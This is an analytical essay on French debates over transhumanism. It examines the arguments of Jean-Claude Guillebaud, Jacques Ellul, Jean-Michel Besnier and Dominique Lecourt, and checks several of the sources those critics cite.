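# Jean-Claude Guillebaud among French critics and champions of transhumanism

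## Guillebaud and his argument against transhumanism

Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Its supporters defend enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise abilities above the normal level rather than to cure illness. Some also look forward to the posthuman, a being so altered or so artificial that it would no longer count as human. Jean-Claude Guillebaud (1944–2025), a French journalist, publisher and Christian essayist, thought this programme amounted to giving up the human condition in the name of improving it.

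Guillebaud, who came from Algiers, made his name as a reporter, first at the regional daily *Sud Ouest* and then at *Le Monde*. Verso's author page, *Jean-Claude Guillebaud*, lists Biafra, Laos, Vietnam, Pakistan and Israel among the wars he covered. In 1972 he won the Prix Albert-Londres, a leading French award for reporters. He later headed Reporters Without Borders, edited books for Paris publishers, and wrote long essays on the moral confusion of the age. He described his return to Christianity in *Comment je suis redevenu chrétien* (2007), and for years he wrote a column in the Catholic weekly *La Vie*. He died in Angoulême in November 2025, aged 81.

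Guillebaud developed his argument over some sixteen years. *Le Principe d'humanité* (2001) asks what a human being is and who now threatens that definition. *La Vie vivante* (2011) challenges the transhumanists directly. *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?*, a short 2017 article for the Quebec review *Relations*, condenses the argument and presents it in its most openly Christian form.

### Transhumanism, convergence and the singularity

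In *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, a hostile but well-documented history, Dounot (2020) traces the word "transhumanism" to a French engineer, Jean Coutrot, who used it in 1939 for a science that would speed up human evolution. The British biologist Julian Huxley adopted it in the 1950s for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. The organised movement came much later, with the World Transhumanist Association, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to found.

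Guillebaud's account of transhumanism rests mainly on two ideas. The first is the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or NBIC. The idea is that progress in one field speeds up the others: computing made modern genetics possible, and nanoscale work gave computing its storage and faster processors. The acronym became famous with *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 400-page report of June 2002 sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. The Ecologist's *Future Perfect?* reports one IBM executive's hope that scientists would soon manipulate bits, atoms, neurons and genes together.

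The other idea is the singularity, which Guillebaud takes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who became a director of engineering at Google in 2012. Kurzweil holds that technical progress is exponential and that the rate of acceleration is itself rising. At some point, change would become so fast that nobody could describe beforehand what would follow. In extracts from *La Vie vivante* published in *La Vie*, Guillebaud (2011) reports the predictions that the twenty-first century will bring as much change as the previous 20,000 years, that machines will reproduce themselves, and that the whole universe will finally "awaken" into consciousness. Guillebaud remarks that ordinary forecasting no longer applies at this stage, so he calls Kurzweil a techno-prophet, a name that French critics, including the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, use for people who expect technology to save or replace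 humanity. The name was partly a joke, but Guillebaud also warned that the reasoning of such people is often coherent and that many of them are brilliant.

### The principle of humanity

Guillebaud first worked out what he was defending without much reference to transhumanists. In *Definition of Man*, a paper on the theme of *Le Principe d'humanité*, he describes three simultaneous revolutions. Globalisation takes away politics' power over society's choices, the digital revolution opens a new continent that nobody has yet learned to civilise, and genetics lets people intervene in the species itself. He thought critics knew how to discuss each revolution separately but had not learned to think about them together. He gives the example of cloning. However seriously an ethics committee deliberates, someone will make human clones if a market for them appears.

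Guillebaud turned to the Nuremberg Code to define what was in danger. The code, a set of rules on human experiments, came out of the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors. He called it the latest official definition of humanity, one given by showing what the Nazis had violated. He drew five boundaries with the help of a passage from Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. He held that a human being differs from an animal, from a machine and from a thing, is more than a collection of organs, and is a subject, an "I", who cannot be reduced to a vehicle for genes.

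This is a loose reading of both texts. The Code consists of ten rules about consent, risk and the right to stop an experiment, and it does not define man. Guillebaud admits that it does not explicitly mention the last two boundaries. The Levi passage describes cattle wagons, tattooed numbers, prisoners who had to lap their soup like dogs, and corpses from which the camps took gold and hair. That supports the boundaries with animals and with things. The passage does not mention machines, although Guillebaud tells his audience that Levi draws that line too. The boundary with machines, which matters most against transhumanism, is therefore Guillebaud's own. It may still be a good one, but he cannot claim the authority of Nuremberg for it.

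Guillebaud was also not hostile to the sciences that had blurred these lines. He accepted from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, that great apes can learn up to three hundred signs, that birds and insects use tools, and that groups of chimpanzees pass on different habits from region to region. He even called the old distinctions between man and animal "generally obsolete". He wrote that genetics holds significant promise and is not in itself the problem. Richardson (2002), reviewing *Le Principe d'humanité*, likewise found that the book warns that biotechnology's sellers exaggerate its benefits and demands limits on its use, but does not call for abandoning it.

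Guillebaud rejected the step from such findings to the claim that no boundary exists. He attacked cognitive scientists who equate the brain with a computer, and the biologist Richard Dawkins for treating the individual as the carrier of selfish genes. He found the philosopher Peter Singer "terrifying" for wanting to extend basic rights to great apes. He also wrongly called Singer an advocate of deep ecology; Singer is a utilitarian who starts from the capacity to suffer. Guillebaud's underlying objection took the form of two questions: who holds human rights if there is no human subject, and why is it worse to kill a man than to switch off a computer if man is only a computer?

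These questions show what we would lose by giving up the boundaries, but not that the boundaries are real. Guillebaud had conceded so much to ethology that he needed further grounds for the line he wanted to keep. He seems to have known this. In *Un pari sur l'humain*, a sympathetic review of a Quebec lecture that condenses the 2001 book, Garand (2005) reports that Guillebaud openly asked for an "act of faith" in the principle of humanity. In 2001 this faith was civic, and he offered it to believers and unbelievers alike.

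### Erased borders

Ten years later he had found people who, as he saw it, celebrated the collapse of the boundaries. The extracts of 2011 and the article by Guillebaud (2017), *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?*, begin the argument in nearly the same words. For transhumanists, he writes, science has erased the borders between the human being and the machine, the animal and even inert matter. In this view, a person is a temporary arrangement of genes and cells, open to any manipulation. Fear and affection come from shifting mixtures of chemicals, and what people used to call the soul is a by-product of connected neurons. Once someone accepts this description, no part of a human being is off limits to engineers.

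Guillebaud follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in tracing this view to cybernetics, the post-war science of control and communication. At ten conferences in New York and Princeton between 1946 and 1953, researchers from several disciplines tried to build a general and purely physical science of the mind. According to Guillebaud's account of Dupuy's reading, they aimed to mechanise the human being, whose fragility they saw as the source of the world's evils.

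The association's 2002 declaration is the best test of how well this fits what transhumanists themselves have written. Guillebaud quotes only its opening, on rejuvenation, higher intelligence, control over one's moods and the end of suffering. Its seventh article would have served him better. In the version Dounot cites, it calls for the well-being of every being capable of feeling, including humans, animals and any future artificial minds. This puts humans in a larger class, but the class is a moral one, and the article leaves open whether a person differs from a machine. A transhumanist can deny that moral status depends on species and still hold that humans differ from apes and computers in many ways. Guillebaud conflates denying the moral importance of species with denying these differences, as he had with Singer.

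The 2017 article is also weak as a report on its own time, because much of it is six years old. The passage on erased borders comes from the 2011 book. So does the passage on the movement's growing power, which covers its research programmes, specialised universities, militant groups and lobbies, and its influence on part of the US federal administration. The article even seems to repeat an error from 2011. Its list of brain chemicals includes "ovocytine", presumably for oxytocin, and the Portuguese translation of the 2011 extracts has egg cells in the same place. Guillebaud's 2017 claim that the project is no longer a fantasy of marginal people also repeats a judgement of 2011, and he adds little new evidence for it.

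### Technology in place of politics

Guillebaud's second charge concerns the effect of technological promises on public life. He argues that promises that modified crops will end hunger, cameras will end urban crime and the artificial womb will free women all reflect a disbelief in politics. If a device will settle the matter, there is no reason to struggle over land, wages or schooling. He calls the result a substitute utopia. After the murderous ideologies of the twentieth century, techno-prophets offer another road to a better future, one that needs no persuasion and no slow education of manners. The argument continues his worry of 2001 that markets had emptied politics, and it owes something to the French thinker Jacques Ellul, from whom he borrowed the image of people swept along by a process that nobody steers. It also applies well beyond transhumanism, since people can believe in technologies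 such as surveillance cameras without being transhumanists.

Guillebaud adds that ethics is foreign to the whole enterprise, and his main evidence is the NBIC report. In 2017 he wrote that the report lacked any social, moral or ethical consideration, apart from a very vague allusion to human well-being and dignity. This is too strong. The report's summary makes the promised gains depend on proper attention to ethical issues and the needs of society, and its overview calls for research on ethical, legal and social consequences from the start. These passages are, however, thin beside the promises. *Carried Away with Convergence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, criticises one contributor for speculating about minds freed from the "human meat-machine" without any serious reflection on the hazards. The same essay notes that the report wanted scientists and the government to counter citizens' concerns,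 which suggests that its contributors saw public doubt partly as an obstacle. Guillebaud could fairly have written that the report treats ethics as an addition to a programme already decided, but not that ethics is absent from it.

Smaller details are doubtful too. Guillebaud puts the number of researchers behind the report at about fifty, while The Ecologist counts 80 contributors. He hints that the transhumanists chose 2002 for their declaration because of the report, but they had drafted the first version in 1998. His claims about money are better supported. One contributor, the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, had joined a nanotechnology lobby the year before, and a month after publication CNET listed national security among the workshop's major themes, alongside cognition and health.

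Guillebaud makes a worse error about Kurzweil, attributing to him an impassioned creed from the *Manifeste des Mutants*, a page-long French text by a group that called itself Les Mutants, with a copyright line of 2003. Its speaker wants to create new species, adopt human clones, devour transgenic feasts, make love in space and debate with robots. Guillebaud says the passage comes from Kurzweil's latest book and quotes it as proof that Kurzweil rejects every brake, limit or prohibition.

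The quotation matches the manifesto closely enough to settle the question of its source, even through the Portuguese translation in which the extracts circulate. It opens with the wish to be the origin of the future and to change life literally and no longer figuratively. The manifesto contains the same wish a few paragraphs in, after an attack on the precautionary principle, and then lists 22 ambitions. Guillebaud's quotation includes 19 of them in the same order, omitting only testing altered brain states, making plans with the reptilian brain, and terraforming Mars. Both lists end with the wish to *tutoyer* the galaxies, or address them with the familiar French "tu", a phrase an American engineer is unlikely to have come up with. It is unclear how the text came to be attributed to Kurzweil.

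The mistake matters because the credo is the most vivid evidence in the extracts for a transhumanism without restraint. Les Mutants did take that position, demanding a "principle of imprecaution" and complaining that caution was suffocating them. But a lyrical pamphlet by a small group reveals little about a man with Google's resources behind him, and Guillebaud's argument about power depends on that man.

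### Two humanities

Guillebaud expected that if enhancement worked, only a minority would have it for a long time, while everyone else, not only the very poor, remained unenhanced. In 2011 he made this point using a 1993 interview in which the American critic Mark Dery raised the same worry with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec answered that people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket, and asked whether anyone today minds that the tyrannosaurs died out. Guillebaud uses the exchange to show how coldly a techno-prophet can look on inequality. The answer is cold, but Moravec was predicting that superintelligent robots would leave all of humanity behind, the enhanced rich as well as the poor, whatever people did.

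By 2017 Guillebaud had adopted a harsher formula from Pierre Legendre, a jurist and psychoanalyst whose warnings he had followed since the 1990s. Legendre had told *Le Figaro* in December 2015 that the West risked entering a "post-Hitlerian" society. Guillebaud argued that producing improved human beings creates a standard that the others fail to meet. Those who remain in their natural state become subhuman by comparison, and the division of mankind into *Übermenschen* and *Untermenschen* returns even if nobody preaches hatred or sets out to dominate, because the ranking follows from the existence of two kinds of people. He concluded that people should resist a "new totalitarianism". Only the comparison with Hitler was new. The 2011 book already expressed the fear of two classes of human being, which does not depend on that comparison.

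### A world without death

In 2017 Guillebaud centred his argument on finitude, the fact that human beings are limited and mortal, and know it. He holds that death "defines" the human condition entirely, whereas some techno-prophets treat it as a defect that engineering will remove. Animals die without knowing that they will, and the Greek gods know what death is but are spared it. He reads the myths in which the gods sleep with mortals as attempts to share, for a moment, in a life that ends and therefore has generations. Making people immortal, he argues, would abolish what they are while meaning only to help them, which Legendre calls an "innocent crime".

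A second argument comes from Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas reasons that if nobody died, people would sooner or later have to stop having children, because procreation is how life makes up for death. The world would then have no young people, and everyone would already be known, without the surprise of someone new. On this view, natality, the constant arrival of newcomers who see the world for the first time, depends on mortality.

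Guillebaud treats these as one argument, but they are better considered separately. The first is that an immortal being would not be human, whatever its life was like. This persuades only readers who already agree that mortality is what defines humans. Jonas's argument does not depend on that view. It concerns a loss that a committed transhumanist could recognise, and it rests on the practical premise that a deathless population would have to stop reproducing. The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, whom Guillebaud cites as an ally, also starts from birth in *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* (2026), where it stands for everything in us that we did not choose.

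Guillebaud acknowledged the appeal of transhumanism, asking who would refuse to escape death. He thought this prospect more tempting than Stalinism's promise of a radiant future, and therefore more dangerous.

### The body and the Incarnation

In the subtitle of *La Vie vivante*, *Contre les nouveaux pudibonds* ("against the new prudes"), Guillebaud turns an accusation back on transhumanists, who present themselves as liberated and tend to regard their religious critics as the puritans. He argues that contempt for the flesh has passed from the religious to the transhumanists. In the table of contents of the Brazilian edition, *A Vida Viva* (2015), the chapter on "hatred of the body" runs from the human being stored on a diskette to pregnancy outside the womb, the digitised image of the body, the promise of perfect health and the capture of pleasure by technology. In each case somebody offers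 to free people from something bodily. Guillebaud also criticises believers in the last chapter, which has sections on religious prudery and on a Christianity that has forgotten itself.

Mind uploading is the clearest case. If a mind is nothing but a pattern of neural circuits, then in principle a technician could copy its thoughts and memories to a hard disk and have the whole person without the burden of a body. Guillebaud noticed that this materialist premise leads to the old religious hope of escaping the body. Plato called the body the tomb of the soul, and supporters of uploading want to leave it even though they do not believe in souls. Guillebaud describes their position as a kind of new spiritualism that still sets soul against body. This is a sharp observation about uploading, but it does not apply to transhumanists who simply want a healthier body for longer.

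Here Guillebaud draws openly on his religion. Christians believe that God took on a human body, so for them the body has a dignity and must not be treated as packaging. They also believe that all people belong to one humanity and are equal before God, and Guillebaud quotes Paul's letter to the Galatians, in which there is neither slave nor free. He thinks these two beliefs explain why the first resistance to transhumanism came from Catholics and Protestants.

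His historical proof is weak. He cites the Valladolid debate of 1550–1551, in which the Dominican Bartolomé de Las Casas defended the peoples of the Americas against Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who relied on Aristotle. Guillebaud says the question was whether these peoples were human at all, but Pope Paul III had affirmed in 1537 that they were, and the dispute was about whether Spain could justly subdue them by force. Sepúlveda was also a priest, so there were Christians on both sides of this argument about domination, though the better side appealed to Paul.

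In 2011 Guillebaud pointed out that Kurzweil's awakening universe resembles the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who welcomed the possible rise of a higher human species and saw it as helping God. Dounot adds that Teilhard himself used the verb "trans-humanise", and that Coutrot was struck by how close Teilhard's ideas were to his own. Teilhard is missing from the 2017 article. Belief in the Incarnation may well have moved Guillebaud and others to resist transhumanism, but it did not stop Teilhard from sharing many of its ideas.

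Guillebaud was more definite about how to approach the problem than about which rules to adopt. He rejected nostalgia for an earlier world, and also catastrophism, because it leaves people feeling powerless. Garand describes his remedy as a critical but "modest" reason and a renewed belief that political will can change things. In 2002 he complained that parliaments were avoiding the subject: France had postponed the revision of its bioethics laws until after a presidential election, and Europe had moved towards patents on the human genome with little public debate. By 2017 he was calling for resistance, and he closed his article by asking whether it would not be better to learn to love life fully than to seek immortality by fleeing our humanity. The article names no technique that the law should forbid.

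## Ellul and Besnier: how technology takes control from people

Guillebaud took the image of a process that nobody steers from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), who taught the history of institutions in Bordeaux. Ellul, a Protestant layman, published 58 books of sociology and theology. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he spent the rest of the war farming, forging papers and hiding Jews. After the Liberation he served for six months as a deputy to the mayor of Bordeaux. The experience convinced him that experts make the real decisions and politicians only appear to, and he never voted again.

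Ellul set out his theory in *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), *Le Système technicien* (1977) and *Le Bluff technologique* (1988). In *Theology of Technique* (2024), the Strasbourg philosopher Frédéric Rognon notes that the first book appeared five years after Ellul wrote it, and concludes that publishers had no interest in its ideas. France was enjoying its long post-war boom, and few readers wanted to hear that technical progress might take away their freedom.

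### Ellul's theory of technique

Ellul used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient method in every field. Machines are one product of that search, but an election campaign, a school or an advertising plan also counts as technique once efficiency becomes the standard for judging it. For most of history, people used tools to depend less on nature. Ellul thought this relation reversed in the mid-twentieth century, when technique became the environment in which people live and they began to serve it. In 1977 he added that computers had joined the separate techniques into a single system.

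Ellul's least welcome claim was that technique grows by itself, with no decisive human intervention. One reason is that in a connected system an innovation in one sector sets off innovations in others, an effect the NBIC report later welcomed as convergence. Another is that technical solutions create new problems, for which people again seek technical solutions. In the lecture *Le post-humain*, Rognon (2017) calls this second mechanism Larsen's law and adds Gabor's law, that everything technically possible will necessarily be done. On this account, engineers and managers do the work but none of them chooses its direction, and they do things because they can, without asking what those things are for.

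Ellul therefore held that technique is autonomous, meaning that politics, economics and morals do not set its course. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite regimes, yet both pursued unlimited growth. When the Socialist François Mitterrand won the French presidency on 10 May 1981, Ellul wrote in *Le Monde* that nothing important had happened. He also thought that efficiency had become the measure of the good, leaving no independent moral standard by which to judge it.

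Rognon illustrates the independence from economics with the conquest of space, which governments pursued at ruinous cost simply because they could. This is a poor example. The two Cold War powers had political reasons for going, and in 1970 NASA dropped three planned Moon landings, largely for lack of money, although it knew how to make them. This also counts against Gabor's law, which at most describes a strong pressure.

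Ellul thought that technique necessarily produces benefits and damage together. He denied that it is good or bad in itself, but he also denied that it is neutral, which would mean that everything depends on how people use it. The computer networks that spread an innovation through the whole system will also spread a breakdown, so the most powerful society in history is also the most fragile. Ellul's claim goes further than the usual remark about side effects, because it means that nobody can keep the benefits without suffering the damage. If this holds for medicine, no law could allow every cure while preventing enhancement.

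Ellul also thought that technique had become sacred. It had stripped nature and religion of their mystery, and people then came to revere technique instead. Rognon suggests that anyone who doubts this should attack the car, the computer or the nuclear power station and see whether people react as if to blasphemy. In *Générations Ellul*, a book of portraits of Ellul's heirs, Rognon (2012) stresses that for Ellul modern alienation comes from this reverence and not from technique as such. The "bluff" in the title of the 1988 book is the talk of freedom that hides this alienation. People have more power than their ancestors and call it liberty, but they can only choose between technical objects and can hardly ever choose to live just as well without them.

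### Non-puissance

If the problem is reverence for technique, destroying machines will not solve it. Ellul asked Christians to "profane" technique, meaning to treat its products as ordinary objects, to use when they are useful and leave alone when they are not. He called the wider attitude *non-puissance*, literally "non-power". It means having the power to do something and choosing not to, which distinguishes it from impotence. Christ practises it in the temptation stories when he declines powers that he could have claimed.

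The political scientist Patrick Chastenet, in an interview with Ranc (2020), calls this more demanding than non-violence. A non-violent person, after all, gives up only one kind of power. Ellul refused to turn the idea into a list of permitted and forbidden techniques, because he thought rules would bring back the legalism from which faith frees people. Each believer had to work out his own way of life.

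Chastenet also rejects the label of technophobe for Ellul. In 1935 Ellul and his friend Bernard Charbonneau wanted machines to take over repetitive work so that everyone could work less, with safeguards to stop capitalists from pocketing all the gains. The philosopher Luc Ferry later accused Ellul of a "hatred of work", but Chastenet thinks Ferry misunderstood him, since Ellul objected to work that had lost its meaning.

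Ellul never wrote about transhumanism. Rognon applies Ellul's ideas to it, presenting the movement as an extreme form of Gabor's law and Christian ethics as the refusal of that law. He adds that transhumanists hope to avoid death, whereas resurrection presupposes that a person has really died. He argues that transhumanists repeat the serpent's temptation in Genesis by wanting to make themselves divine, and that Christians should resist them by *non-puissance*.

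The theological point is clear, but the sociological one needs more argument than Rognon gives it. Ellul described a society that does things because it can, without a purpose. Transhumanists, however, state their purposes at length, which are less disease, longer lives and better minds. A follower of Ellul could reply that these are justifications for research that would go ahead anyway, and that may be true of some laboratories. But it has to be shown case by case, and citing Gabor's law as evidence would be circular.

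### Does Ellul leave room for action?

If technique grows without decisive human intervention, choosing to abstain looks pointless. Ellul strengthened this objection by arguing that the system also absorbs revolt, leaving protesters free to rage in art and culture, where they do it no harm. The philosopher Olivier Abel met this difficulty as a young admirer of Ellul. In 1969 he copied passages of Ellul onto large sheets and stuck them on the walls of his lycée. But Rognon reports that Abel found in Ellul only a way of saying No to the world, and turned to the philosopher Paul Ricœur for something he could say Yes to.

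The standard reply is that critics have read only half of Ellul's work. He paired his sociological books with theological ones, and *Éthique de la liberté* (1975) is the counterpart of the 1954 book. On this view, only God is outside the system, so faith lets believers see technique for what it is and refuse some of it. Ellul admitted that anyone who read only the social criticism would repeatedly find that it lacked answers. He was honest about this, but he thereby conceded the objection to readers who do not share his faith.

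Ellul's own conduct is a better answer to the objection. In the 1970s he and Charbonneau organised resistance to a huge state plan for developing the Aquitaine coast, and they saved a good part of it from being built over. If a few determined people near Bordeaux can halt a process, even locally, it is not fully autonomous. It seems fairer to read self-augmentation as a tendency that is hard to resist. This is a weaker claim than Ellul makes in his most sweeping sentences, but it is enough to make *non-puissance* worth practising.

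### Guillebaud among Ellul's heirs

Ellul contributed for decades to *Sud Ouest*, Guillebaud's first newspaper. When Ellul's daughter Dominique collected his newspaper articles in *Penser globalement, agir localement* (2007), Guillebaud wrote a testimony for the volume. Rognon also counts Guillebaud among the sixty heirs in *Générations Ellul*. The book is based largely on interviews in which Rognon asked a single question, how Ellul's thought had affected the person's ideas and commitments. He was looking for people who acknowledged a debt to Ellul, even a critical one, so they did not have to agree with him. The sixty also include Gilbert Hottois, a Belgian philosopher who later wrote in sympathy with transhumanism.

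Neither the published extracts of *La Vie vivante* nor the 2017 article names Ellul, and their argument partly contradicts his. Guillebaud blames people such as Kurzweil and the company behind him, the lobbies, and politicians like Gingrich. Ellul would consider them replaceable. In his view, if Kurzweil had never joined Google, someone else would have pursued the same research, also without a reason for doing so.

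Guillebaud and Ellul also disagree about what drives the process. Guillebaud's 2001 warning about human cloning sounds like Gabor's law, but he saw the market as the driving force, while Ellul thought technique would advance even at a financial loss. Guillebaud also wanted to revive political will, which Ellul had dismissed as an illusion after his six months at the town hall.

Guillebaud's version is easier to act on, because a parliament can regulate a company or expose a lobby but can't do either to an impersonal process. He also runs a greater risk of error, since his argument depends on identifying the right culprits, and with the mutants' creed he got them wrong. The same mistake would not have weakened Ellul's argument, in which individuals do not matter. But this also makes Ellul's theory hard to test, since almost any event will fit it.

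### Besnier: wanting to be replaced

Neither of them explains very well why people would willingly accept all this. Besnier, who taught philosophy at the Sorbonne, makes that his main question. In *Demain les posthumains* (2009), he argues that human beings have become unbearable to themselves, partly because society offers them too many choices and constantly demands performance. In *Analyse de la problématique des arguments moraux entre le transhumanisme et l'humanisme*, a master's thesis that examines the book's arguments in detail, Tavangarrizi (2011) shows that Besnier turns to Ellul at this point. People envy machines for their power and animals for their untroubled lack of self-awareness. In both cases they want relief from the work of being a self. Besnier finds the wish to leave the body behind paradoxical, because desire would end with the body.

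In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, a lecture at the Institut Diderot in Paris, Besnier (2023) argued that shame at being born rather than made becomes a wish to be an object. He began with the German philosopher Günther Anders, who in the 1950s described a "Promethean shame" that people feel when they compare themselves with the things they make and find themselves inferior. He then took from the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg the "fatigue of being oneself", the idea that depression has replaced guilt as the typical complaint of the age. Finally, he returned to Anders to argue that we die for good because nobody can duplicate us, whereas a factory can always make another copy of a product. Anders told of a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit or find a spare man to take his place.

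Besnier thinks transhumanists offer to satisfy this wish. They promise to bring birth under control and to abolish suffering, illness, ageing and death. He holds that a being without any of these would no longer be human.

The account is suggestive, but the dying man is weak evidence for it. He may simply have wanted to live, as people did long before there were factories. Besnier also uses a kind of argument that he dislikes in others. He has often debated Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur with whom he wrote *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), a book on transhumanism in twelve questions. Besnier recalls that Alexandre once told someone who did not want to be immortal that this proved the person was depressed, and he asks what one can do with such arguments. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own claim that a general depression explains the desire for immortality.

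The exchange with Alexandre also bears on Ellul, who meant the inevitability of technology as an accusation. Besnier reports that Alexandre sees no way out, and that humanity must either board the train of artificial intelligence or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future". This is close to Gabor's law, but Alexandre uses the inevitability to urge people to board.

Ellul described a process that no one directs, but Besnier adds that some engineers now want to lose control. He borrows the point from Dupuy, Guillebaud's guide to cybernetics. Descartes hoped to master nature, while today's engineer wants his own creations to surprise him, and is a sorcerer's apprentice by vocation rather than through weakness. Besnier had seen a similar change in his work with French defence researchers. Everyone had assumed that a soldier controlled each drone, but seven or eight years later,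 by 2023, some drones were acting on their own.

### The quarrel over the Enlightenment

Transhumanists often present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, an idea Besnier calls fallacious because he distinguishes progress from rupture. Progress, he argues, is continuous and preserves humanity's chances, so that later generations can still recognise the good they have inherited. Someone who awaits the singularity as a salvation wants a leap that breaks this continuity. As an example, Besnier recalls a meeting in Paris at which a woman objected that people, unlike robots, have consciousness. The American speaker, who he thinks was the transhumanist James Hughes, threw up his arms and said "alas".

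This argument works against those who hope for the singularity, but not against someone who wants to gain a longer life and a better memory gradually. Condorcet, as much an Enlightenment thinker as anyone, expected in the 1790s that human life would lengthen with no limit that could be fixed in advance. When the philosopher André Comte-Sponville asked Besnier to distinguish transhumanists from posthumanists, Besnier answered that transhumanists stress the transition to an enhanced human being, while posthumanists think about the point at which humanity gives way to something else. By his own definitions, then, the charge of rupture applies mainly to posthumanists.

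Besnier draws a firmer line between repair and enhancement. A doctor and former member of parliament in the audience said he already felt enhanced by his glasses, stents and artificial hip. Besnier replied that these had only repaired him, since they restored a capacity normal for the species. A person with shark genes for sensing electric fields, or one who could go for days without sleep, would be enhanced. But he also fears that a patient's need for repair will become an opportunity to impose an enhancement. This is a milder form of Ellul's claim that nobody can separate technology's benefits from its harms.

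### From a wider humanity to the defence of limits

In 2009 Besnier asked how people might live in an "enlarged humanity" that would include animals and robots. Tavangarrizi therefore classes him as a moderate, less alarmed than the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who treats human nature as fixed. By 2023 Besnier was asking whether the posthumanist future was desirable and answering "certainly not". He now wanted people to accept their finitude and restore the value of vulnerability.

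He had also grown suspicious of enlargement itself. In the lecture he compared the transhumanists to ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers, who want to bring humans and non-humans together in a kind of parliament, because he thought both groups wished to be done with the human being as we have known it. The journalist Ariel Kyrou objected that these ecologists care about limits and the body, while transhumanists want to abolish limits and escape the body. Besnier granted the difference over the body but kept the comparison, though fourteen years earlier he had been asking a question rather like Latour's.

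This brings Besnier close to Guillebaud, since both defend finitude and suspect that transhumanists dislike the body. But while Guillebaud traces transhumanism to a powerful minority that imposes its project on everyone else, Besnier traces it to a weariness that most people share, and which would remain if the minority lost its money. So he is calmer about politics. When a listener asked whether posthumanism was a modernised Nazism, he conceded that both dream of a new man, but pointed out that the Nazis practised eugenics through the state, while transhumanists are generally libertarians who regard the state as obsolete. Unlike Guillebaud, who feared a "new totalitarianism", he saw no totalitarian project in the movement, though he added that he might be naive. He expected something more like a scramble in which the rich save themselves.

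They also place religion on opposite sides of the debate. Besnier compares transhumanists to the gnostics, sects of the first Christian centuries who believed that a clumsy or malevolent maker had botched creation and that it had to be done again. He says the movement has a "soft religiosity" that blesses the loss of confidence in human beings. Guillebaud could have accepted the comparison, since early Christian writers fought the gnostics partly in defence of the body. But for him that defence depends on the Incarnation, which Besnier does not use. Besnier relies instead on people's ability to exchange symbols that invite a reply, resist their own automatic reactions, and spend time on things that serve no purpose, such as poetry. Resisting automatic reactions is nearly Ellul's *non-puissance* without Christ, and it gives an unbeliever a reason to hold back that Ellul's theology could not.

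## Lecourt and Ferry: humanists who reject both alarm and unlimited enhancement

Like Besnier, who defends human limits, the philosophers Dominique Lecourt (1944–2022) and Luc Ferry argue without appealing to religion. But they think pushing back those limits is an old and proper human activity. They don't think it can go as far as transhumanists believe, but it alarms them less than it does most critics of transhumanism.

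### Lecourt's two camps

Lecourt, a philosopher of science and a pupil of Georges Canguilhem, published *Humain, posthumain* in 2003, when few people in France had heard of transhumanism. He wanted to know why Western societies disliked the biotechnologies their own laboratories were developing. In a Czech review of the 2011 reissue, also titled *Humain, posthumain*, Fridrichová explains that Lecourt found two camps. The "bio-catastrophists" see cloning and genetically modified crops as crimes against the human species. The techno-prophets expect technology to release the mind from matter. Both camps believe humanity as we know it is about to end, but they disagree about whether to mourn it.

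Lecourt's boldest claim is that these two beliefs share a religious origin. Lambert (2009), in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, describes that origin as a faith that gives technology a mission to save the world. The textbook *Grandes questions contemporaines* cites Lecourt for the more specific idea that technology is meant to fulfil the Christian dream of a return to paradise.

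In *Le catastrophisme ambiant nous empêche de préparer l'avenir*, Lecourt (2011) traces catastrophism back to the Christian idea of time as an arrow, which other civilisations thought of as a circle. Enlightenment thinkers kept the arrow but made it point to progress. They expected science to bring comfort, comfort to remove the causes of conflict, and people to become morally better. This faith survived until after Hiroshima. Catastrophists then kept the belief in the unlimited power of science, but they expect it to lead to Hell rather than Paradise.

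The history is plausible, but it can't show that the fears are mistaken, since a belief with religious origins may still be true. Lecourt calls the claim that humanity now has the means to destroy itself a "metaphysical thesis", but it has been a reasonable description of nuclear arsenals for decades. His objection to people who present this destruction as inevitable is stronger.

Lambert doubts that everyone fits into the two camps. Lecourt places the techno-prophets in the United States and the alarmed camp in Europe, represented above all by Jonas and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. But Lambert points out that another German philosopher, Peter Sloterdijk, took the posthuman seriously enough to cause a scandal in 1999, and that Bostrom found support at Oxford. Fukuyama is even harder to place, since Lambert lists him among the techno-prophets, while Bourgois (2017), in *De l'humain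 au posthumain*, makes him the leading example of the opposite camp.

Lecourt also believed that radical fear of technology leads to violence. He ended the book with an appendix on Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent bombs to American scientists and engineers for years before his arrest in 1996. Kaczynski is a poor test of where such ideas lead. He admired Ellul's 1954 book, but Ellul started from the same view of technique and concluded that Christians should renounce power.

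### Technique and the invention of norms

Most critics of biotechnology say it threatens human nature. Lecourt replied that human nature exists only in the imagination of some social contract theorists. He based this on his view of technique, which is almost the opposite of Ellul's.

In *La technique et la vie*, a lecture he gave in Marseille, Lecourt (2008) argues that technique long preceded science, contrary to the usual view of technique as applied science. Human beings made tools because they were weak animals facing forces much stronger than themselves. Science developed late, often to deal with a problem that technique could not solve. Galileo drew on Renaissance engineers' questions about ballistics and hydraulics, and Sadi Carnot opened the way to thermodynamics by studying the efficiency of steam engines. On this view, technique grows out of life and extends it, and its aim of overcoming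 natural limits is neither good nor bad in itself.

A major new technique, such as the wheel or electricity, destroys a familiar world and opens another that nobody could have foreseen. It also changes what people mean by "nature". Lecourt therefore thinks that biotechnology has shaken a picture of human nature that came from an earlier stage of technique. People had built natural law and natural morality on that picture, so they feel as if morality itself were collapsing.

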